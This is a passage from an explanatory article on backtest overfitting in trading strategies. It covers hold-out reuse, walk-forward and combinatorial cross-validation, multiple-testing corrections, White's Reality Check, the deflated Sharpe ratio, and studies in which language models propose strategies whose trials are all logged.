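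A short hold-out also provides weak evidence. Over five years, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is 0.45. A rule with a true ratio of 0.5 therefore has a 13% chance of showing a negative one, and a rule with a true ratio of zero has the same chance of showing more than 0.5. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against using hold-outs with fewer than 1,000 observations, which they say means 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly. But 1,000 daily returns cover only four years and leave a standard error of 0.5, so the number of years is a better guide to precision than the number of observations.

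### Twenty useless rules against one hold-out

Suppose a researcher tries 20 independent rules, none with any skill, on a four-year hold-out. The standard error of each rule's ratio is 0.5, so a rule passes a one-sided test at the 5% level if its ratio is above 0.82. As with the 20 climate indices, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the best of the 20 has an expected ratio of 0.93.

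Researchers usually test one rule, see it fail, change something and go back to the hold-out, rather than trying all the rules at once. If each new rule is independent of the last and has a 5% chance of passing by luck, one is more likely than not to have passed by the fourteenth attempt. The write-up may then describe only that rule and its hold-out test, so the result still seems to have less than a 5% chance of being luck. By then the hold-out is in-sample data because it was used to choose the rule, even though nobody fitted a parameter to it.

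The damage is worse if the researcher uses the hold-out results to build the next rule. About ten of the 20 useless rules will show a positive ratio, with an average of 0.40. Each may look unimpressive alone, but a portfolio of those ten, if they are independent and equally volatile, has a ratio of 0.40 × √10, or 1.26, on the hold-out. That is 2.5 standard errors above zero, even though the portfolio's true ratio is zero.

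Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, ran a larger experiment of this kind. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no method could be right more than half the time on new data. They used half the points for training and the rest as a hold-out. They kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard error from zero, then predicted each label by a vote of 500 of them. The predictions were right more than 63% of the time on both halves.

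The same arithmetic explains this figure. A variable that survived the screening had, by luck, a correlation of about 0.015 with the label in the hold-out data. The combined vote of 500 such variables is shifted towards the right answer by 0.015 × √500, or about 0.34 standard deviations, which makes it right 63% of the time on the hold-out data, but the shift disappears on fresh data.

### The reusable hold-out

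Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to put a program called Thresholdout between the researcher and the hold-out. Suppose that the researcher wants to know how often a rule makes money. The program works out the share of profitable days in the training data and in the hold-out, then compares them:

1. If the two shares differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds a little random noise, it returns the training figure.
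2. If they differ by more, it returns the hold-out figure, also with noise added.

If a rule made money on 53% of training days, the researcher is told "53%" whether its hold-out figure was 52% or 54%. The researcher therefore can't select the rules that were slightly luckier in the hold-out, the practice that produced the false results above. When a rule fails, the researcher learns its hold-out result only approximately. The idea comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics about a group while revealing almost nothing about any one member.

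With a threshold of 4 percentage points, the program prevented the overfitting in the experiment. In a second experiment, in which 20 of the variables did predict the label, the researcher could still find a good classifier.

Failures use up a budget, and the program stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of failures it can handle grows roughly with the square of the size of the hold-out. *The Generic Holdout*, a later paper on the same problem, puts the limit for ordinary adaptive reuse at a roughly linear rate, so twice the data supports only about twice as many queries.

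For trading rules, the guarantee requires an impossible amount of data. The theorem in Dwork, Feldman and colleagues' *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) covers quantities between 0 and 1, such as the share of profitable days. For 20 queries, 95% confidence and an accuracy of 10 percentage points, it requires about 1.1 million observations even with the smallest budget, or around 4,500 years of daily returns. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants in the proof for direct use, and their experiment used a hold-out of 10,000 points, but that is still 40 years of trading days. A 4-point threshold is also too coarse to distinguish a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 from a useless one, because the former makes money on only about 52.5% of days.

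The theorem also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which describes markets poorly. Somebody must also keep the hold-out data from the researcher. The organiser of a forecasting contest can do that, but the past prices of the S&P 500 are already public.

### Walk-forward tests

A walk-forward test imitates what a forecaster would have done at the time. The researcher fits the rule on the first five years, applies it to the next month, adds that month to the data, refits, and repeats these steps until the data end. Fifteen years of data give ten years of test results, so the standard error is 0.32, compared with 0.45 for a five-year hold-out. The test also shows whether refitting helps the rule adapt when the market changes.

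The researcher can still use hindsight in such a test, even though the rule never uses a price from its own future. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, point out that the researcher knows afterwards how the model did "out of sample" and can go back and try other predictors. Twenty useless rules tested this way have the same 64% chance of producing at least one pass.

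A researcher can also search over start dates for the test period. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, report that for simple regressions, picking the most favourable split between fitting and testing can raise the false-positive rate from 5% to more than 20%.

### Cross-validation with four blocks

Cross-validation uses each part of the data in turn for testing, so the result does not depend on a single split. In some versions, the researcher refits the model for every split. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022), for example, trains a new trading agent on each combination of blocks and averages the results on the blocks left out. Five blocks with two left out would give ten combinations, each using 60% of the data for training.

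Bailey and colleagues' method, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, doesn't refit anything. It takes the returns of all the trials as given and tests how well the researcher picks among them. Suppose that there are four rules and four blocks of equal length, A to D. The rules are equally volatile, so the one with the highest return also has the highest Sharpe ratio:

| Return (%) | A | B | C | D | Total |
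|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Rule 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| Rule 3 | 0 | −1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Rule 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four. For each, the method finds the best rule on those two blocks and looks up its place among all four rules on the other two:

| Blocks for choosing | Best rule | Its return there | Its return on the other blocks | Its place there |
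|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Rule 1 | 10 | 2 | Third |
| A, C | Rule 1 | 9 | 3 | Third |
| A, D | Rule 1 | 11 | 1 | Last |
| B, C | Rule 2 | 8 | 8 | Second |
| B, D | Rule 2 | 9 | 7 | Second |
| C, D | Rule 2 | 9 | 7 | Second |

The next step turns each place into a relative rank, ω, by counting from the bottom and dividing by the number of rules plus one. Third place out of four is second from the bottom, so ω = 2/5. The method then takes the logit

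λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω))

which is negative when the chosen rule is in the lower half and positive when it is in the upper half. Here λ is −0.41 for third place, −1.39 for last and 0.41 for second.

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the probability that the rule with the best in-sample result falls below the median of all the rules out of sample. The estimate is the share of splits with a logit of zero or less, which here is three out of six, or 50%. PBO describes the process of choosing a rule rather than any one rule. Rule 2 was the best over the whole period and made money in every block, but a researcher who saw only block A and one other block would have chosen a different rule.

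Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks, which give 12,870 splits (their manuscript prints 12,780). With four years of daily data, each block covers three months, which preserves most patterns within a month.

They applied the method to the seasonal rule from the earlier section, the best of thousands tried on random prices, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The PBO was 55%, and the chosen rule lost money in about 53% of the test halves. They then generated new random prices and added a real seasonal pattern by raising returns on the first five days of each month. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, not much higher than before, but the PBO and the share of losing test halves were both only 13%, so the method distinguished two backtests that looked almost equally good.

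In another example, the PBO was 74%. For a real investment strategy, the manuscript gives 4% in one paragraph and 0.04% in the next. Both are below the 5% limit that Bailey and colleagues suggest.

### Testing the method

When Bailey and colleagues plot the chosen rule's result in one half of the data against its result in the other, the slope is usually negative. This is the same compensation effect as in their random walks with a fixed average, and again the negative slope does not predict losses after launch. The two halves of every split add up to the same history, so for any one rule the slope is exactly −1 if volatility is constant, however good the rule is.

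Bailey and colleagues tested what they call full overfitting on 100 random series, each shifted so that its Sharpe ratio over the whole period was exactly zero, and found a PBO close to 100%. The shift guarantees that result, because a series that gains in one half must lose in the other. Without the shift, the halves would be independent, and the rule that did best in one half would have a 50% chance of falling below the median in the other. The expected PBO for rules without skill is therefore 50%, close to the 55% for the seasonal rule.

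The shift also affects the milder cases. When one rule had a ratio of 1 and the other 99 had a ratio of zero, simulations by Bailey and colleagues gave a PBO between 70% and 80%. A rough calculation gives about 44% if the ratios are true values and luck can vary over the whole period. Bailey and colleagues checked their estimates against two other methods and found an average error of 2.1 percentage points, but those checks could not reveal the problem because they used the same shifted series.

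The large number of splits also suggests more precision than the method has. Bailey and colleagues calculate a standard error below half a percentage point as if the splits were independent samples, but they all come from the same 16 blocks, and each division appears twice, with the training and test halves swapped. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticises the method for neglecting how strongly its test sets are correlated. Because the calculation covers every possible split, repeating it always gives the same number, and the uncertainty comes instead from having only one history.

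PBO can be high even when the chosen rule is good. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that if all the rules are good and nearly equal, the winner in one half of the data will often fall below the median in the other. A rule that loses money can still get a low PBO, since it only has to beat most of the other candidates. The method overstates the risk somewhat because each choice uses half the data, while the researcher's real choice used all of it.

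**Every trial has to be in the table.** If a researcher leaves out failed trials, the winner's rank is wrong and the PBO is usually too low. Adding hopeless trials also lowers it, because any reasonable rule will beat them. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a study of trading strategies that language models propose, software records every trial in a ledger and checks that the table has one column for each. Outsiders can't do the same for a bank's index because they would need the returns of every rejected version over the same days, and as *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* points out, they can't reconstruct those returns from published averages.

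It isn't always clear what belongs in the table. If an automated search improves a rule step by step, Bailey and colleagues want only the final version included, which hides the search that produced it. Including every step, as the ledger does, fills the table with weak early versions that are easy to beat. The problem is worse when later results guided the changes. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* notes that a researcher who revised a prompt after seeing 2024 returns can't test it on 2022 data as though the revised prompt had existed then.

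The method for estimating the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) mixes early and late blocks of data, so a favorable regime tends to help a strategy in both halves. This helps isolate the effect of selection, but it means that the PBO does not measure the loss when the regime ends. If all the data come from a period of falling interest rates, a rule that depends on falling rates can have a PBO near zero and still fail as soon as rates rise. The PBO also does not detect incorrect assumptions about trading costs, because they affect both halves.

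### The case for using all the data

Some econometricians think splitting the sample is usually a mistake. Inoue and Kilian argue that a test on the full sample is no more likely to find a false pattern than a test on held-out data, provided both use the right thresholds for the number of models tried. The full-sample test is usually better at finding real patterns because it has more data. Diebold, who helped devise the most popular test for comparing forecasts, agrees. He writes in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015) that the test was never meant for comparing models on artificially held-out data, and that simpler and more compelling full-sample methods exist.

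Splitting the data can greatly reduce a test's power. Suppose a researcher has 20 years of data and one fixed rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5. A one-sided test at the 5% level detects the positive Sharpe ratio 72% of the time when it uses all 20 years, but 47% of the time when it uses only the last ten.

Testing on the full sample keeps its advantage even after a correction for the number of rules tried. Suppose the same rule is one of 20 and the other 19 are useless. If the researcher tests all 20 on the full sample and divides the 5% significance level by 20, the good rule passes 28% of the time. If the researcher instead picks the best rule on the first ten years and tests only that one on the last ten, the good rule is picked about 41% of the time and passes in 47% of those cases, so it is found only 19% of the time.

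Inoue and Kilian's own results are similar, except that walk-forward tests sometimes have more power than the full-sample test when the regression test allows for effects in either direction and the researcher has searched over models.

The argument depends on readers knowing how many rules the researcher tried. If all 20 are useless and the researcher reports only the best, as though it were the only one tried, the full-sample test has a 64% chance of a false positive. A hold-out that the researcher uses only once keeps that chance at 5%, even if readers never learn about the other 19. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2011) formalise this trade-off in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*. Using all the data would be best if modellers were honest, but when they search for a good fit and misreport it, a policymaker can discourage this by keeping some data back.

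Hansen and Timmermann add that estimated models are harder to overfit on held-out data, where errors in their coefficients make the forecasts worse. In their simulation with 50 observations, one model with four useless predictors had a 5% chance of beating the benchmark in-sample by a given margin. Reaching the same 5% chance on held-out data required searching over 4,845 such models.

This protection applies to models with estimated coefficients. A fixed trading rule, such as buying on the eleventh business day, has no estimation error to lower its measured performance, so 20 tries are enough to create a serious risk of a false result. Hansen and Timmermann also warn that their result relies on standard thresholds. Some newer tests compensate larger models for their estimation error, which weakens the protection.

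The other reply is that a rule can stop working. Suppose a rule had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 for ten years and zero for the next ten. Its average over the full sample is 0.5, so it will pass a full-sample test 72% of the time, but it will pass a test on the last ten years only 5% of the time. Inoue and Kilian count this in favour of the full sample, because the rule did work for part of the period. They are right if the question is whether prices were ever predictable. But someone about to invest needs to know whether the rule still works, and the test on the last ten years is better for that.

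Inoue and Kilian therefore have the better argument when one researcher controls and records the whole search and the relationship is stable. Neither condition is likely to hold for a product that somebody is trying to sell.

### Freezing the rule before the outcomes exist

The most secure hold-out is data that do not yet exist when the strategy is chosen. If researchers write down the complete rule, including how they will measure success, before those data arrive, they cannot fit it to the results. Scientists have a similar practice called preregistration, in which they publish their plan of analysis before they see the data. Dwork and colleagues call it safe, but say it can be burdensome and may limit the kinds of analysis a researcher can do.

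For an investment strategy, the main cost is time. Over y years, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is about 1/√y. To pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, the measured ratio has to be 1.64 standard errors above zero. For an 80% chance of passing, the true ratio has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher:

years needed ≈ ((1.64 + 0.84) / true Sharpe ratio)²

For a true ratio of 0.5, that is about 25 years. Requiring the measured ratio to be two standard errors above zero raises it to 32:

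| True Sharpe ratio | Years for an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level | Years for an 80% chance of exceeding two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 69 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 32 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 2 |

The first section gave sixteen years as the time needed for a *measured* ratio of 0.5 to be two standard errors above zero. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 has only an even chance of measuring that high. After 5.6 years, the average length of a live record in Liu's sample of bank products, such a strategy has a 32% chance of passing a test at the 5% level and a 12% chance of having lost money relative to cash.

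A live record can refute an extravagant backtest much sooner than it can confirm a modest one. If a product claims a ratio of 1.5 and its true ratio is zero, less than three years of live returns give an 80% chance of rejecting the claim at the 5% level.

Testing many frozen strategies together also saves time. The average return of 25 independent strategies over one year is as precise as one strategy's average over 25 years. The combined test shows whether a firm's strategies work on average, though not which ones do, and it saves less time if the strategies hold similar positions.

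Any change to the rule or the measure of success after the test starts creates a new trial, and the wait begins again. A firm that freezes a rule but decides afterwards whether to compare it with cash, shares or its peers has three chances to pass.

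## Correcting for the number of strategies tried

An investor who cannot wait 25 years to test a frozen rule on new data can instead use the whole backtest and demand stronger evidence the more rules the researcher tried. Most methods start from the p-value, which is the chance that a strategy without skill would do at least as well as the one observed. A test at the 5% level accepts any strategy with a p-value below 0.05.

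### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the chance of accepting at least one worthless strategy. The false discovery rate is the expected share of accepted strategies that are worthless, counting the share as zero if no strategies are accepted. A firm that accepts 40 strategies, two of them worthless, has made a family-wise error, but only 5% of the strategies it accepted are false discoveries.

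Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, compare the methods on six strategies. Each method raises the p-values, and a strategy passes if its adjusted value is still below 0.05:

| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.020 |
| 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.020 |
| 0.045 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
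| 0.06 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.060 |

Five of the six strategies would pass if each were the only one tested. Bonferroni's method multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, and only one strategy still passes. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five and so on, and raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. Two strategies pass under Holm's method. Both methods keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, and every strategy that passes under Bonferroni's also passes under Holm's, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni's is that it is simpler.

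The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted strategies that are worthless. Suppose the firm accepts every strategy with a p-value of 0.0135 or less. If all six were worthless, an average of 6 × 0.0135 = 0.081 would pass. Four passed, so the estimated worthless share is 0.081/4, or about 2%. The method repeats this calculation for each p-value and assigns each strategy the lowest estimated share at which the firm could accept it. Four of the six strategies survive this correction.

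This version is valid if the tests are independent or positively related. Harvey and Liu use a stricter version that is valid for any kind of dependence and multiplies by a further factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/6 = 2.45. The same four strategies survive, though the adjusted value is now 0.0496. With 1,000 tests, the extra factor would be about 7.5.

Harvey and Liu prefer to control the false discovery rate in finance. They think family-wise control suits something like a space mission, where one failed part is a catastrophe, whereas an asset manager with many strategies can tolerate a few duds. This is less reassuring to someone buying a single product. The 5% is an average over everything accepted, and a strategy that barely passed is more likely to be worthless than one that passed easily. (If every strategy tried is worthless, the two error rates are the same, because any discovery is then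 false.)

A strategy that fails a corrected test may still predict returns, as the dispute over published stock-market predictors showed. Chen (2024), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, limits how many of those predictors could be false. Most of the limits imply that at least 75% are true, and the tightest implies at least 91%. The simplest kind of limit uses the fact that worthless predictors pass 5% of the time, so if 20% of everything tried passes, at most a quarter of the passes can be worthless.

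López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026), in *The False Discovery Rate in Finance*, object that nobody can calculate the false discovery rate from reported in-sample results alone when those results come from a search. In the example, the 20% has to be a share of everything tried, which published papers don't report. A mechanical search that records every ratio it forms avoids this problem, but its false discovery rate may differ from that of published research.

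### The Harvey–Liu haircut

Harvey and Liu turn the adjusted p-value back into a Sharpe ratio. In their example, a strategy has a ratio of 0.75 over twenty years:

1. Multiply the ratio by the square root of the number of years to get a t-statistic of 3.35.
2. Convert this into a p-value, which is about 0.0008.
3. Adjust for 200 independent trials. The chance that at least one worthless strategy does this well is 1 − (1 − 0.0008)²⁰⁰, or 0.15.
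4. Find the Sharpe ratio that would have a p-value of 0.15 in a single test. It is 0.32.

The haircut is therefore 57%. Harvey and Liu also apply the method to three well-known stock strategies, before trading costs:

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | t-statistic | Haircut, 10 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares cheap relative to earnings | 0.43 | 2.99 | 27% | 50% | 62% |
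| Momentum | 0.67 | 4.70 | 11% | 19% | 23% |
| Betting against volatile, market-sensitive shares | 0.78 | 7.29 | 5% | 8% | 9% |

The haircut is smaller for strong results because p-values fall extremely fast as the t-statistic rises. Allowing for 50 trials multiplies a small p-value by about 50. At a t-statistic of 7.29, a p-value 50 times larger corresponds to a t-statistic of 6.64, which is hardly lower. At 2.99, the same adjustment cuts the t-statistic in half. For strong results,

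adjusted t² ≈ t² − 2 ln N

so the search takes a fixed amount off the square, and a large square barely notices.

Harvey and Liu conclude that the usual 50% haircut is too lenient for Sharpe ratios below 0.4 and too harsh for those above 1, which should lose at most 25%. But the haircut depends on the t-statistic, and therefore on the length of the backtest. With 100 trials, a Sharpe ratio of 1 loses 25% if the backtest covers twenty years, but 96% if it covers five. Many bank products have backtests of about ten years, and a buyer who applied the 25% limit to them would reduce their Sharpe ratios by far too little.

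The same method can be used to set a minimum return. A strategy with 10% volatility and twenty years of monthly data must average 4.4% a year to pass a single test at the 5% level. With 300 tests, the false-discovery correction raises the minimum to 7.4%.

### The Reality Check and its successors

Bonferroni's method counts overlapping rules, such as a 50-day and a 51-day moving average, as separate trials. The econometrician Halbert White found a way round this in 2000 with a test called the Reality Check, which gets the effect of the overlap from the data. It needs the daily profit of every rule tried, measured relative to a benchmark such as cash:

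1. Calculate each rule's average profit and note the highest.
2. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of days at random from the real one, using the same days for every rule.
3. For each rule, subtract its real average from its average in the artificial history, and note the highest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the highest result matches or beats the real winner's average.

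The test resamples the rules' profits, so the researcher does not have to rerun thousands of rules on artificial prices. It draws the same days for every rule, so two similar rules stay similar in each artificial history, and including both raises the maximum little more than including one.

The null hypothesis is that no rule in the set beats the benchmark. The subtraction in step 3 treats every rule as if it exactly matched the benchmark, including rules that lost heavily, so bad rules make it harder for good ones to pass.

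Suppose that rule A beats the benchmark by 5% a year with a standard error of 2 points. On its own, it would easily pass, because a one-sided 5% test requires only 3.3%. Now add rule B, which loses 20% a year with a standard error of 10 points. Nobody would choose B, but step 3 treats it as a break-even rule with very noisy results, which could have gained 15% by luck. This raises the threshold for the best rule to about 16.4%, so A no longer passes.

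Peter Hansen's Superior Predictive Ability test (2005) divides each rule's average by its standard error, so that noisy rules no longer dominate. It also stops treating clearly bad rules as break-even ones. With five years of daily data, a rule counts as clearly bad if it is about two standard errors below the benchmark. B is exactly on that borderline, but even if it stays in, the bar for A falls to about 3.9%, and A passes. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin, 2026) describes Hansen's test as the less conservative of the two and uses it as one of five checks in a commercial rating of backtests.

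Both tests establish only whether at least one rule beats the benchmark. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf devised a stepwise version that identifies which ones do. It accepts every rule above the threshold, removes those rules, calculates a lower threshold from the rest, and repeats until no more pass. This improves on the Reality Check as Holm's method improves on Bonferroni's, while still controlling the family-wise error rate. Bad rules still raise the threshold unless the researcher also adopts Hansen's treatment of them.

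### A century of technical trading

In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (1999), Sullivan, Timmermann and White applied the Reality Check to technical trading rules, which use only past prices and volumes. Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron had found in 1992 that 26 simple rules predicted the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Correcting for only those 26 rules would have been too lenient, because traders had been trying such rules since the nineteenth century and the ones still in use in 1992 were presumably those that had worked.

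Nobody could count all those trials, so Sullivan and colleagues built a set of 7,846 rules to represent what traders might have tried, including moving averages, breakouts from a recent price range and rules based on volume. They tested the rules on 100 years of daily prices. The best rule beat the benchmark over the period of the original study, even after the correction, but it did not do so over the next ten years, 1987 to 1996.

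Over a long enough record, a rule with a modest Sharpe ratio could survive a correction for thousands of trials. If all 7,846 rules were independent, the best would need to be about 4.4 standard errors above zero. Over a century, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is 0.1, so a ratio of 0.44 would be enough, or less if the rules overlap. The rule's later failure could be bad luck, since ten years is a short test, or markets could have changed. The correction could only show that the rule's earlier success was probably not due to the search.

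### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The Reality Check requires a full history for every trial. The deflated Sharpe ratio of Bailey and López de Prado needs much less: the winner's returns, the number of trials N and the variance V of the trials' Sharpe ratios. It uses the expected maximum of N worthless trials, derived earlier, as a hurdle:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

The score is then

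DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4) ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, T is the number of returns, and the Sharpe ratios are per period. The skewness γ₃ is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis γ₄ is high if extreme returns of either kind are common. Both raise the standard error of a good Sharpe ratio. Normal returns have a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

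Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 1,250 daily returns, about five years, and is the best of 100 independent trials. Suppose also that returns are normal and the trials' ratios vary only by luck, so V is 1/1,250. The strategy's daily ratio is 1.5/√252 = 0.0945, and the hurdle is 2.53/√1,250 = 0.0716 a day, or 1.14 a year. The strategy's ratio is 3.3 standard errors above zero, which gives a score above 0.999 without the correction. It is only 0.81 standard errors above the hurdle, so the correction lowers the score to 0.79.

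The score of 0.79 is the chance that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.14 would measure below 1.5. Reading it as a 79% chance that the strategy has skill is a mistake, because that chance also depends on how common skill is. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists this kind of misreading among five common errors in the use of Sharpe ratios.

Suppose that one search in ten contains a rule with a true ratio of 1.5, and that all other rules are worthless. In 1,000 searches, the good rule reaches 1.5 in the backtest about 50 times. The other 900 searches produce a winner at or above 1.5 by luck about 4% of the time, or 37 times. So a little over half of these winners are good rules. If only one search in a hundred contains a good rule, the share falls to about one in nine, although the score is the same.

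The 4% in this example reveals something else about the score. If the best of 100 worthless trials reaches 1.5 only 4% of the time, then a test based directly on the maximum would accept the strategy at the 5% level, but a score of 0.79 falls well short of the usual cutoff of 0.95:

| Independent trials | Hurdle | Deflated score | Chance that the best worthless trial reaches 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
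| 1 | 0 | above 0.999 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.53 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 0.30 | 98% |

The formula uses the standard error of one strategy chosen in advance. The best of 100 independent results varies less than that, because an unlucky trial is never the best. A cutoff of 0.95 is therefore stricter than it appears. It requires a ratio of about 1.88 here, which the best of 100 worthless rules would reach in about one in 700 searches. If the trials are highly correlated, they share most of their luck, so the best result varies nearly as much as that of any single strategy, and worthless rules would pass the cutoff in roughly one in 20 searches.

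The hurdle is also too high when some of the trials have skill. V then includes real differences between strategies, and the formula treats them as luck. In the earlier example of 100 trials over four years, with true ratios that have a standard deviation of 0.6, the winner's expected backtest and the hurdle are both 1.98. A typical winner would therefore score about 0.5, even though winners' true ratios average 1.17. In such a search, the score mainly measures whether the winner stands out from the other trials.

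### When outsiders don't know the number of trials

All these corrections depend on the number of trials, which sellers rarely publish. In the table, the same strategy scores 0.96 with 10 trials and 0.53 with 1,000, so a seller who leaves out most of the trials can make a failing strategy pass.

The correlation between trials matters just as much. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar*, studied automated searches and found that a hundred trials amounted to 6 to 8 independent ones on one measure and about 14 to 32 on another. The strategy in the example would score 0.97 with 7 independent trials and 0.91 with 25. Even with a complete log of trials, whether the strategy passes can therefore depend on which measure is used.

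The variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios can correct for some of the correlation between trials. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tests 901 versions of a strategy that bets on the price gap between PepsiCo and Coca-Cola shares. The best has a Sharpe ratio of only 0.28, yet its deflated score is 0.42. If the versions had been independent and worthless, a ratio of 0.28 would have needed more than a century of data to score that well. The 901 ratios must therefore have been close together, as expected when versions differ only in their settings. The paper rightly says that the low score does not prove the strategy has no edge.

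Harvey and Liu simulate the missing trials from a model of published stock-market factors that allows for unpublished tests and for correlation. This is reasonable for a new factor in US shares but harder to justify for a bank's currency strategy, whose designers searched a different set of rules.

An outsider can also calculate how many worthless strategies someone would have to try to get the reported result by chance. For the strategy with a ratio of 1.5 over five years, the expected maximum reaches 1.5 at about 1,350 independent trials. A computer can easily run that many, so the backtest should not impress anyone who knows nothing about how the seller found it. If the ratio were 1.5 over twenty years, the number would be in the billions, and the outsider could stop worrying about the trial count and look for other problems.

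Even honest researchers have difficulty deciding which trials to count. Someone who tests a single momentum strategy has run one trial, but chose momentum because thousands of others had already tested it. The correction for one trial is zero, which would be right only if the idea had not come from the data.

### Automated searches that log every trial

Software can at least make the researcher's own count of strategies tried reliable. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, a language model proposes the strategies. The ledger of trials is complete because the model can only choose from a fixed menu of signals and rules, and every proposal has to go through one testing program. The model receives only results from 2017 to 2021, and the years 2022 to 2025 are held out.

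OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for large US companies, and the log reached 102 trials. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares equally. The hurdle was 1.21 and the deflated score was 0.86, so the system did not certify the strategy. Its Sharpe ratio on the held-out years was 0.18. The best strategy from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did worse, with a deflated score of 0.18 and a Sharpe ratio that fell from 0.44 to −0.33 on the held-out years.

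The probability of backtest overfitting was only 1% for the GPT-4.1 strategy, so it gave no warning. It was low because most of the other candidates lost money and the winner kept ranking above them. The deflated score did better, but luck in the search is unlikely to explain the whole collapse, because the best of 102 independent worthless rules would reach 1.69 over five years less than 1% of the time. Market conditions may have changed, and the log may also have missed a large part of the search. A language model is trained on decades of writing about which trading signals worked, including in 2017 to 2021, and the log does not count any of those trials.

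The score also depends heavily on how the researcher classifies a strategy. Holding all the shares in equal weights scored 0.45 when the system corrected for the 102 trials, and 0.99 when the system treated it as a single strategy specified in advance. The higher score is fairer because the strategy did not come from a search.

Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, tested whether language models that read company news could predict share prices. They logged every variant they tried and locked away the 2026 results until they had frozen the analysis. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.055 with later returns in one validation quarter and 0.065 in the next, but only 0.020 in the locked period. Some trading conditions they picked from the validation data had Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8 there but then failed. None of the strategies they had specified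 in advance survived trading costs and the deflated Sharpe ratio.

In these studies, the correction comes after the search. Gençay's later study applies it during the search, so that the system accepts a strategy only if it clears a threshold based on all the trials so far. But the search also produces the statistics that determine the threshold, so it can lower the threshold without finding a better strategy. To prevent this, Gençay proposes setting a minimum for part of the calculation in advance, or never letting the threshold fall. A search that can influence its own threshold also needs an outside check, and Gençay judged every search by its results on held-out data.

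Of 37 searches with the hurdle, 36 ended with a report that nothing could be certified, while all 16 searches without it ended with a reported strategy. No selected strategy in either group had a held-out Sharpe ratio distinguishable from zero. The hurdle therefore changed the system's reports, but there is little sign that it changed what the system found. It could also save effort, since searches that stopped once the hurdle rose above their best result reached the same conclusion after eight or nine trials.

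### Planting real signals

A system that rejects nearly every strategy may be telling good strategies from bad ones or may just be strict, and a researcher has to know which strategies are real to tell the difference. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, generated sets of 40 strategies, gave five of them a real positive return, and compared two ways of choosing. Search alone always adopts the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio over 322 days. The acceptance rule adopts the best strategy that passes four checks, and adopts nothing if none passes. One check requires a deflated score of at least 0.95, and the others concern the stability of the profits and the amount of data.

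Zheng repeated this 400 times for each strength of signal. Strength here is the average t-statistic of a real strategy over the 322 days:

| Strength of real signals | Search alone: false adoptions | Acceptance rule: adopts anything | Acceptance rule: false share of adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.87 | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

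Zheng writes that the rule reduces false adoptions to zero when signals are weak. In the weakest case, however, the rule adopted only about seven strategies, and 40% of them were false. That is too few adoptions to tell whether the rule did better than search alone. The evidence is good at a signal strength of 1.44, where the rule adopted about 19 strategies and all were real. Choosing at random among the winners of the search would have had about a 0.5% chance of producing that result.

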